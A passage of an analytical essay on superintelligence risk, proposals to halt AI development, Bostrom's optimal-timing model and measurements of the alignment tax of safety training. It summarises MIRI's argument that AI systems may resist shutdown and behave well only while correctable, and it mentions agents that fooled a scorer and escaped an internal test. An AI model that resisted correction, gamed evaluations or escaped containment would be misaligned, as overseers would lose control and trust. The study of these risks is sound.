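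They also expect such systems to pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. A chess program captures pieces because captures help it win, without any hatred of its opponent. Similarly, an AI system with almost any long-term goal would be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on, kept the goal unchanged and controlled more resources. People who might shut the system down or retrain it would be obstacles to that goal.

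This would be less dangerous if developers could choose the goal. But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares the process to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now draws them to junk food.

Tests may not reveal that an AI system has the wrong goal. A system that people can still correct has a reason to behave well whatever its goal, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once it could overpower them. MIRI compares this to an employer watching a candidate who wants real power play a board game. The employer would learn little about how the candidate would use real power. Developers can fail many times with weak systems but may get only one attempt with a system strong enough to stop them from correcting it.

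Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung is the top.

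*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that experience with AI so far does not resemble this ladder, and that the book discusses accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. One reply is that people can learn from failures they survive, but in the case that matters "failure kills the observer". Even if AI improves smoothly, a safety method developed on weak systems has to work on the first system that could kill its developers.

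The Hugging Face break-in in July fits both accounts. The agents' efforts to fool the scorer show the kind of gap between what developers intend and what training produces that worries MIRI, but OpenAI survived the failure and could learn from it. Neither side can test in advance whether lessons from such systems will apply to much stronger ones. According to a critique in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares also do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

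### Who has to prove what

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Their argument doesn't establish a figure that high, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), argues that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. It points out that nuclear regulators, among others, require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

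If the danger is anywhere near that large, a company that wants to impose it on everyone else should have to show that it has made the risk small, rather than leaving critics to prove that disaster is certain. Some companies have accepted part of this principle. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes an OpenAI promise to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate it safely, and similar promises from Meta and Anthropic. But because these promises are voluntary, each company decides for itself whether it has to stop.

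MIRI's governance team rated the dangers of four possible paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025):

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
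| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements, and those for a halt assume that countries enforce it. The team concedes that enforcing a halt would be difficult, that a halt would delay AI's benefits, and that it is "not a complete strategy" because people would still have to decide how to resume. Since few governments want a halt today, the team mainly asks for the ability to impose one later, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would call conditional stabilization.

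Scher and colleagues think delaying the halt itself would be risky because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

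### What evidence could end a halt

MIRI's governance team would keep a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. It thinks this could take decades and admits that nobody yet knows all the technical problems researchers would have to solve. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions for resuming. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

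A record of this kind might come from blind trials. Suppose one team secretly trained a harmful goal into each of 100 models, and a second team found the goal every time. If the second team's true failure rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, since

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048.

The trial would therefore do little to rule out failure rates below 3%, and even a rate just under 3% is a large risk if one failure could be fatal. The trial would also use goals that people had planted in models they could still control, and a goal that arose by itself in a much more capable model might be harder to find.

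More trials would reduce the statistical uncertainty but could not remove the doubt about stronger models. MIRI says researchers would need a theory that connects behaviour in training with behaviour after release, and that the decisive test of any such theory could happen only once. Taken strictly, this means no experiment could satisfy the condition for ending the halt. In practice the halt would end when enough experts found the theory and the weaker tests convincing, so the decision would depend heavily on who chose the experts.

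The 2025 statement's other condition, strong public support for building superintelligence, is also vague. A poll quoted in the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. That is far from strong support, but the statement doesn't specify what share of people would be enough, or in which country.

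In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argues that some advocates set the standard too high. He says that waiting for a formal proof of safety or near-complete consensus ignores the danger that builds up in the meantime. He assumes that other existential catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, pose a risk of about 0.1% a year, a risk that safe superintelligence might greatly reduce.

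Suppose five years of research cut the chance that AI causes extinction from 20% to 5%, and each further year cut it by only 0.05 percentage points. On Carlsmith's reasoning, waiting longer would then add more danger than it removed, so development should resume. Under the 2025 statement's condition, the halt would continue, because few scientists would call a 5% chance of extinction safe. Continuing the halt would make sense if researchers might make a breakthrough, but then the estimate of 0.05 points a year would be too low.

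### Why Carlsmith supports restraint, and what stands in its way

Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to be able to restrain AI development. Safety research takes time, and if developers reach a dangerous stage before it is ready, more talent will not make up for the lost time. He says that people who accept this possibility but reject all restraint have in effect chosen a plan "to die" if restraint proves necessary. With good coordination, he would expect a slowdown of several years.

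He pictures a separate approval for each new stage of development, rather than a single pause followed by a return to racing. Safety research would continue throughout, much of it done by AI systems. MIRI is doubtful about relying on AI systems for this research, because one able to solve alignment may already be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to increase human intelligence, so that smarter researchers could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a halt is likely to hold.

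A company with a lead can use some of it for safety without anyone's permission, but only while the lead lasts. A national government can restrain all the companies in its territory, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that. Agreements between rival states are much harder because political leaders have to want them and each side must be able to detect cheating.

Counting chips will not be enough if algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months (3.3 halvings) to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but secret research is much harder to find than a data centre. Carlsmith therefore thinks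 a large coalition could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

### How a halt could concentrate power

Carlsmith worries most that a halt could put too much power in too few hands. Within one country, though, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but builds none, and manufacturers still compete.

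This arrangement is hard to copy between hostile states. If an American company asks an international body for permission to train a new model, the inspectors need to study the company's methods, and some inspectors may be Chinese or secretly working for China. American officials will assume that the methods will leak and help a hidden Chinese project, and Chinese officials will have the same fear about their own companies' methods.

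Rivals could avoid the problem by sharing all their secrets, perhaps in one joint project. Or a single country could become strong enough to impose the halt on everyone else and decide alone when to resume. Either way, the people who decide whether anyone may build advanced AI could also end up controlling it. The surveillance needed to find secret research on algorithms would give them even more power.

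Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing more of what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. But an expiry date would put the burden of proof back on those urging caution. If member states failed to agree on a renewal, development would resume even though nobody had shown it was safe.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help authoritarians, but they consider the present course worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to people who expect alignment to succeed. It is weaker if alignment fails, as MIRI expects, because nobody would control the superintelligence. The danger from an oppressive halt then has to be weighed against extinction.

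A halt could also help authoritarian states catch up with democracies. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. Carlsmith criticises safety advocates who dismiss this drawback, because a permanent AI-powered dictatorship would also be a catastrophe. He also warns that a clumsy halt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

### Permanence, lost benefits and countries that refuse

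A halt could become permanent if researchers never met its condition, or if the officials enforcing it wanted to keep their powers. Bostrom has warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues answer that governments could end a long halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but are not confident it would be enough. Carlsmith believes it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, though he doubts that any halt could last forever.

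The loss of benefits is easier to limit. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and allow new special-purpose systems, such as those for self-driving cars. Patients would still lose any treatment that only a more capable general system could find. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to taking the gamble on their behalf, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent would make the decision more legitimate, but a majority could vote for a delay that a dying minority would not accept.

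Countries that refuse to join are a more serious threat to a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the US and China stopped, another country would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, then impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a rogue project. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union.

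If MIRI is right, a country outside the treaty would gain nothing by building superintelligence, because its people would die with everyone else. But a government that doubted MIRI would expect enormous gains from building it, and fewer competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

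## What delay costs, and how much risk it would justify

A government that halts AI to prevent a catastrophe also delays any cures that more advanced AI would have found. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much delay is justified given that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, whereas critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment, and could also die while waiting for a better surgeon.

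The paper counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, everyone who might be born later counts too, so extinction is much worse because it also prevents all those lives. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

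### Launch now or never

The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years without it, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which makes the average remaining life about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If *p* is the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average life when

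(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below 97%.

That limit depends on how much AI would lengthen and improve people's lives. If medicine gave people only 20 extra years, the risk would have to be below 33% for them to gain from launching. If their lives also became twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Building AI later is also an option, though. If a year of research would reduce the danger from 90% to 50%, even someone who cared only about living longer should wait.

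### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose a developer could launch today with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it waits a year, a fraction *m* of people will die in the meantime, and each of them will lose a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. Everyone who survives the year will gain from the fall in *p*. Waiting therefore pays, roughly, if *p* falls during the year by more than

*m*(1 − *p*).

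The exact threshold in Bostrom's model is about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is the annual death rate after launch, because people also live through the year of waiting. He sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. At a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

The model assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best time to launch is

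*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. A negative answer means launching at once. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. By then the risk is 18.6%, and research no longer lowers it fast enough to make up for the deaths.

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. With an initial risk of 50%, people should launch immediately if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting achieves little. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because researchers soon finish most of the work. Waits of several decades are best only when the risk is extreme and falls slowly. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years.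 The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years, a mistake that a reader pointed out under the LessWrong version.

The formula also implies that safety research may lead people to launch sooner rather than more safely. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, whether it started at 20% or 50%. A one-off discovery that cut today's risk from 50% to 20% would shorten the wait from 9.4 years to eight months, but the risk at launch would still be 18.6%.

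*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a related conclusion by weighing the one-off danger of launching AGI against other dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who mainly value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely.

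### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then drops the assumption that people value every year of life equally. If people discount the future, giving less weight to later years, a 1,400-year life is worth less to them, which favours a longer wait. A better quality of life after launch favours a shorter wait. He also accounts for caution about risk, since few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Economists model this caution with a curved utility function, in which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before.

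The table shows how long it is best to wait when research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
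| Additional years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With all these changes included, people would still launch with about an 18% chance of killing everyone in the first case and 21% in the second.

The prospect of a better life after launch justifies more risk only up to a point, because it also makes it more important that people live to see it. With a 3% discount rate and research that removes 10% of the risk a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%, however good the future would be.

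The best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people may not survive a wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore usually prefer an earlier launch. One opposing view is that 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On that view, the young have much more to lose than the old have to gain, so the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

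### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they could then study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. The first 16 months with AGI would cut the risk almost in half, which would take nearly 13 years at the pre-AGI rate.

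The best policy in this scenario is a short pause between building AGI and launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should last about nine months if the risk today is 20%, about 16 months if it is 50%, and a little over two years if it is 80%. If developers could also bring AGI forward, then at a risk of 20% or 50% they should build it at once and pause for 16 months before launching it. At 80% they should not speed up.

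Tests during the pause would help, because developers could launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by two years but slightly increase the risk. Tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

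A leading company could use its own lead for such a pause. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is less likely to become permanent. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which might be enough for the four most productive months of the pause but not for all 16.

His slogan gives less guidance about a slowdown in 2026 than it appears to. The paper deliberately leaves AGI undefined, so two people who accept all its numbers could disagree about whether AGI has arrived. One could oppose Amodei's waiting periods because they delay AGI, while the other could support them as the start of the pause.

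### More income or longer life

Much of Bostrom's tolerance for risk comes from the prospect of longer life. Higher incomes alone would justify far less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any given year. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

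In a simplified example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year gains them 10% more consumption, and the expected loss is 1% of six times their consumption, or 6%, so they should continue. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

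If every doubling of income is worth as much to them as the last, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer but have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%, because they would already have most of what money can buy and little reason to risk their lives for more.

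Jones also found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. If AI halved a constant death rate, life expectancy would double, and someone who cared only about length of life would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50%. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and better software should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to end ageing, even if they agree about everything else.

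Society can also make AI safer by spending money instead of delaying development. For someone with 40 years left who values each at six years' consumption, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth 0.01 × 40 × 6 = 2.4 years of consumption. On this valuation, people should be willing to pay a great deal for research that reliably makes AI safer, but it is hard to know how much risk a given sum would remove.

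### Objections that change the numbers

The most important number to check is Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, which is more than three times the actual rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom gets his figure by assuming that everyone faces the same constant risk of death. This gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people with decades left to live are very unlikely to die this year.

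With a death rate of 0.75% and a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 0.6 percentage points a year under the rough rule, or 0.5 under the exact one. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction matters less once the model includes discounting and a better life after launch, but it still changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about 2.4 years.

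Several readers questioned the 1,400-year life expectancy. One argued that a million or a billion years would have been just as reasonable and would favor immediate launch in almost every case. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but replied that longer lifespans don't have that effect in his fuller models. Even in the simple formula, raising life expectancy to a million years shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, assuming a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress.

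A much shorter life after success would change the best delay more. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is 2.5 years if success brings 200 years of life, and nearly 11 years if it brings 60. The average gain also depends on how many people have access. If only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, the world's average lifespan would rise by a few hours. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would share in the benefits.

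Another commenter objected that failure could be worse than death, for instance if the owners of a powerful AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. The model gives failure a value of zero. If failure were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 49%.

Bostrom accepts that more delay would be justified if people could live much longer without superintelligence. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI if everyone could be confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. In his five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 16 months to a little over six years if the death rate collapses when AGI arrives. One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it models safety research in great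 detail. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people could have much of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk of building it, which would strengthen the case for specialised medical AI during a halt.

The model also leaves out the danger from an AI system before its launch. In the model, developers can wait a year to launch a finished AGI at no extra risk, except in a variant where the general death rate rises. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal test. If an unlaunched AGI could do something similar on a larger scale, rushing to build one would bring the danger forward, and some of the pause would have to come before AGI exists.

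### Counting future generations

The most common complaint is that the paper ignores everyone not yet born. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be one part of a better view, like one party in a parliament. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

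Even a little concern for later generations delays the launch by years in the simple model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years. People can then expect about 1,010 more years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Every launch in that part of the paper is delayed by at least four years.

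On an impersonal view, where all that matters is whether humanity survives, the calculation ignores individual deaths during a delay and counts only the danger from other catastrophes. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for that danger, the same rule gives much longer waits. The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20% and that research removes 10% of it a year.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly rate | Fall in AI risk needed to justify another year | Best wait |
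|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at the paper's death rate | 2.5% | 1.9 points | 8 months |
| Lives, at the present world death rate | 0.75% | 0.5 points | About 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 29 years |

None of these rows includes discounting, and the last leaves out the benefits that living people would miss. Most people care about both their own lives and humanity's survival, so their answer would probably lie between the first row and the last. Still, the best wait in this example ranges from months to decades even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer.

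### Objections to the whole approach

Other critics would reject the answer even with better numbers. Jan Kulveit, commenting under the LessWrong version, objected that people want more than long and healthy lives. They may also want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that AI might help them understand the world and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. His reply concedes much of Kulveit's point, because living people have that wish too, and the paper is supposed to be about what is good for them.

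Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. An advocate of the model could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström considers that reply paternalistic, and unacceptably so when the gamble might kill everybody.

Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. The commenter thinks the gamble is even worse, because the plan would leave survivors to continue the human race.

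Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. The simple model ignores inequality and the falling value of extra years. He also suggested that killing part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. The first reply deals with the 97% figure, but the later models still allow launches with a risk of around 20%, which by the same reasoning is equivalent to killing one person in five. The second reply is more promising, but it relies on a moral principle missing from the model. Anyone who thinks it is especially wrong to kill people for others' benefit may also think it wrong to expose them to a deadly risk without their consent.

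Häggström would require consent from most of the world's population. Bostrom did not answer him directly, but he told Kulveit that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the options. He said the analysis can be useful whoever ought to decide about AI, and that the decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process anyway. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence would choose for everyone, including people who would rather live out their 40 years.

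## What safety techniques cost in capability, compute and time

In Bostrom's model, people gain safety by waiting, but much safety work has other drawbacks. A developer that retrains an AI model, or runs software to check its conversations, may end up with a weaker model or a larger computing bill. Jensen Huang's claim that speed versus safe products is a false choice depends largely on how big these drawbacks are.

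### How researchers measure an alignment tax

The basic method is to compare a model with a copy that differs only in the safety technique. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, before and after safety training. A model that falls from 70% to 67% has paid a tax of three points. If the score rises, the tax is negative, and researchers call it an alignment bonus.

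A safeguard may lower a model's test scores and also make it refuse harmless requests, which researchers count in samples of ordinary conversations. It may use extra compute, either once during training or every time someone uses the model. It also takes staff time to build and test, which papers rarely report. A technique can have a small effect on one of these measures and a large effect on another.

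To measure how much capability is lost to safeguards, researchers who have only the finished model have to recreate a version without them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a way to do this with four large open models. The researchers alter each model's weights to remove the internal signal that produces refusals, then compare the altered model with the original in several languages, because testing only in English could miss a larger loss elsewhere. But the alteration may also damage other abilities, and the comparison would then understate the loss caused by the safeguards.

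### Training on human preferences

Some of the earliest measurements involved no training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested a prompt meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of tests, the prompt significantly lowered small models' scores but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured the tax of a more powerful technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning makes highly ranked answers more likely. The team hired about 40 contractors, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

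At first the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The team then also rewarded the model at each training step for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
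| Reasoning about facts in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible next event (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on these tests, but less when the prompt had no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2.

The remedy, which reversed most of the capability loss, also doubled the time this stage of training took. Even so, the whole RLHF run used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) RLHF added about 1.6% to the original compute, and the remedy accounted for roughly half of that.

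These results mainly concern helpfulness. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it wrote much more when asked for toxic text. The experiment showed that OpenAI could cheaply make a model more obedient, which is only part of making it safe.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models on contractors' judgments. For helpfulness, contractors asked for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. On seven standard tests, small models lost capability after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved when the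 prompt had no solved examples and did about as well as before when it had some. Bai and colleagues warned that anyone who studied only small models could have wrongly concluded that the training reduces capability in general.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, and the details of the training evidently matter too. OpenAI's model was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest, yet it lost capability until the team changed the training. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, its score without solved examples fell from 78.1 to 74.3, while Anthropic's large models improved.

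Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Because of this conflict, a model can keep all its knowledge and still become too cautious to be as useful, which general tests can miss.

The size of the tax also depends on how far developers take RLHF training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that models lost more capability as their reward increased. Of the remedies tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best. A developer can adjust this average to get more alignment or keep more capability, so there is no single figure for how much capability is lost to RLHF.

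### Safety training for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of adding safety training to a model already trained to reason. They trained two copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, each on a different set of 1,000 example responses to harmful questions. Every response in the first set, DirectRefusal, consisted of a short stock line of reasoning and a refusal, while those in the second, SafeChain, used long chains of reasoning.

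The team tested the models on mathematics and science, then asked them 1,000 new harmful questions and had an automated judge assess the answers.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers but lowered the model's test scores by seven points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered scores by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so measuring compute alone would miss DirectRefusal's large loss in capability.

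Two other reasoning models, built from the same base model, gave less consistent results with SafeChain. DeepSeek32B lost only one point on a science test, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and so resembled its own output.

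The experiment is only a rough guide to how much capability is lost in preventing serious harm, since one of the harmful questions printed in the paper asks for a Spanish swear word. The team did not measure how often models refused harmless requests, so the full loss may be greater. The reasoning average includes a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, where one answer changes the score by more than three points. That could explain some of SafeChain's effect, but not a 31-point drop that appears across all three tests.

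Most later remedies try to keep safety training from disturbing what a model already knows. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the safety tax as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones. The paper compares ordinary safety training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA avoids the safety tax on reasoning.

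*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* takes a more mathematical approach, called orthogonal gradient projection. Suppose *g* is the direction in which changing the weights would most quickly increase a model's errors on general tasks, and *s* is the change that safety training would make. The simplest form of the method replaces *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − [(*s* · *g*) / (*g* · *g*)] *g*,

which removes the part of *s* that lies along *g*. Since *s*′ · *g* = 0, a small enough change leaves general errors almost unaffected. Large changes can still do damage, and the method gives up some safety if the part it removes was useful.

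Other researchers change the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to write better ones, and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and capability, so DirectRefusal's brevity may not have caused the damage. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines examples of safe reasoning with moderately difficult questions and rewards a program can check.

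*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies it covered left a slight loss in capability. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, because the result depends on how models are trained and tested. DirectRefusal's 31-point loss is therefore best understood as the result of a crude method.

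### Changing the training data

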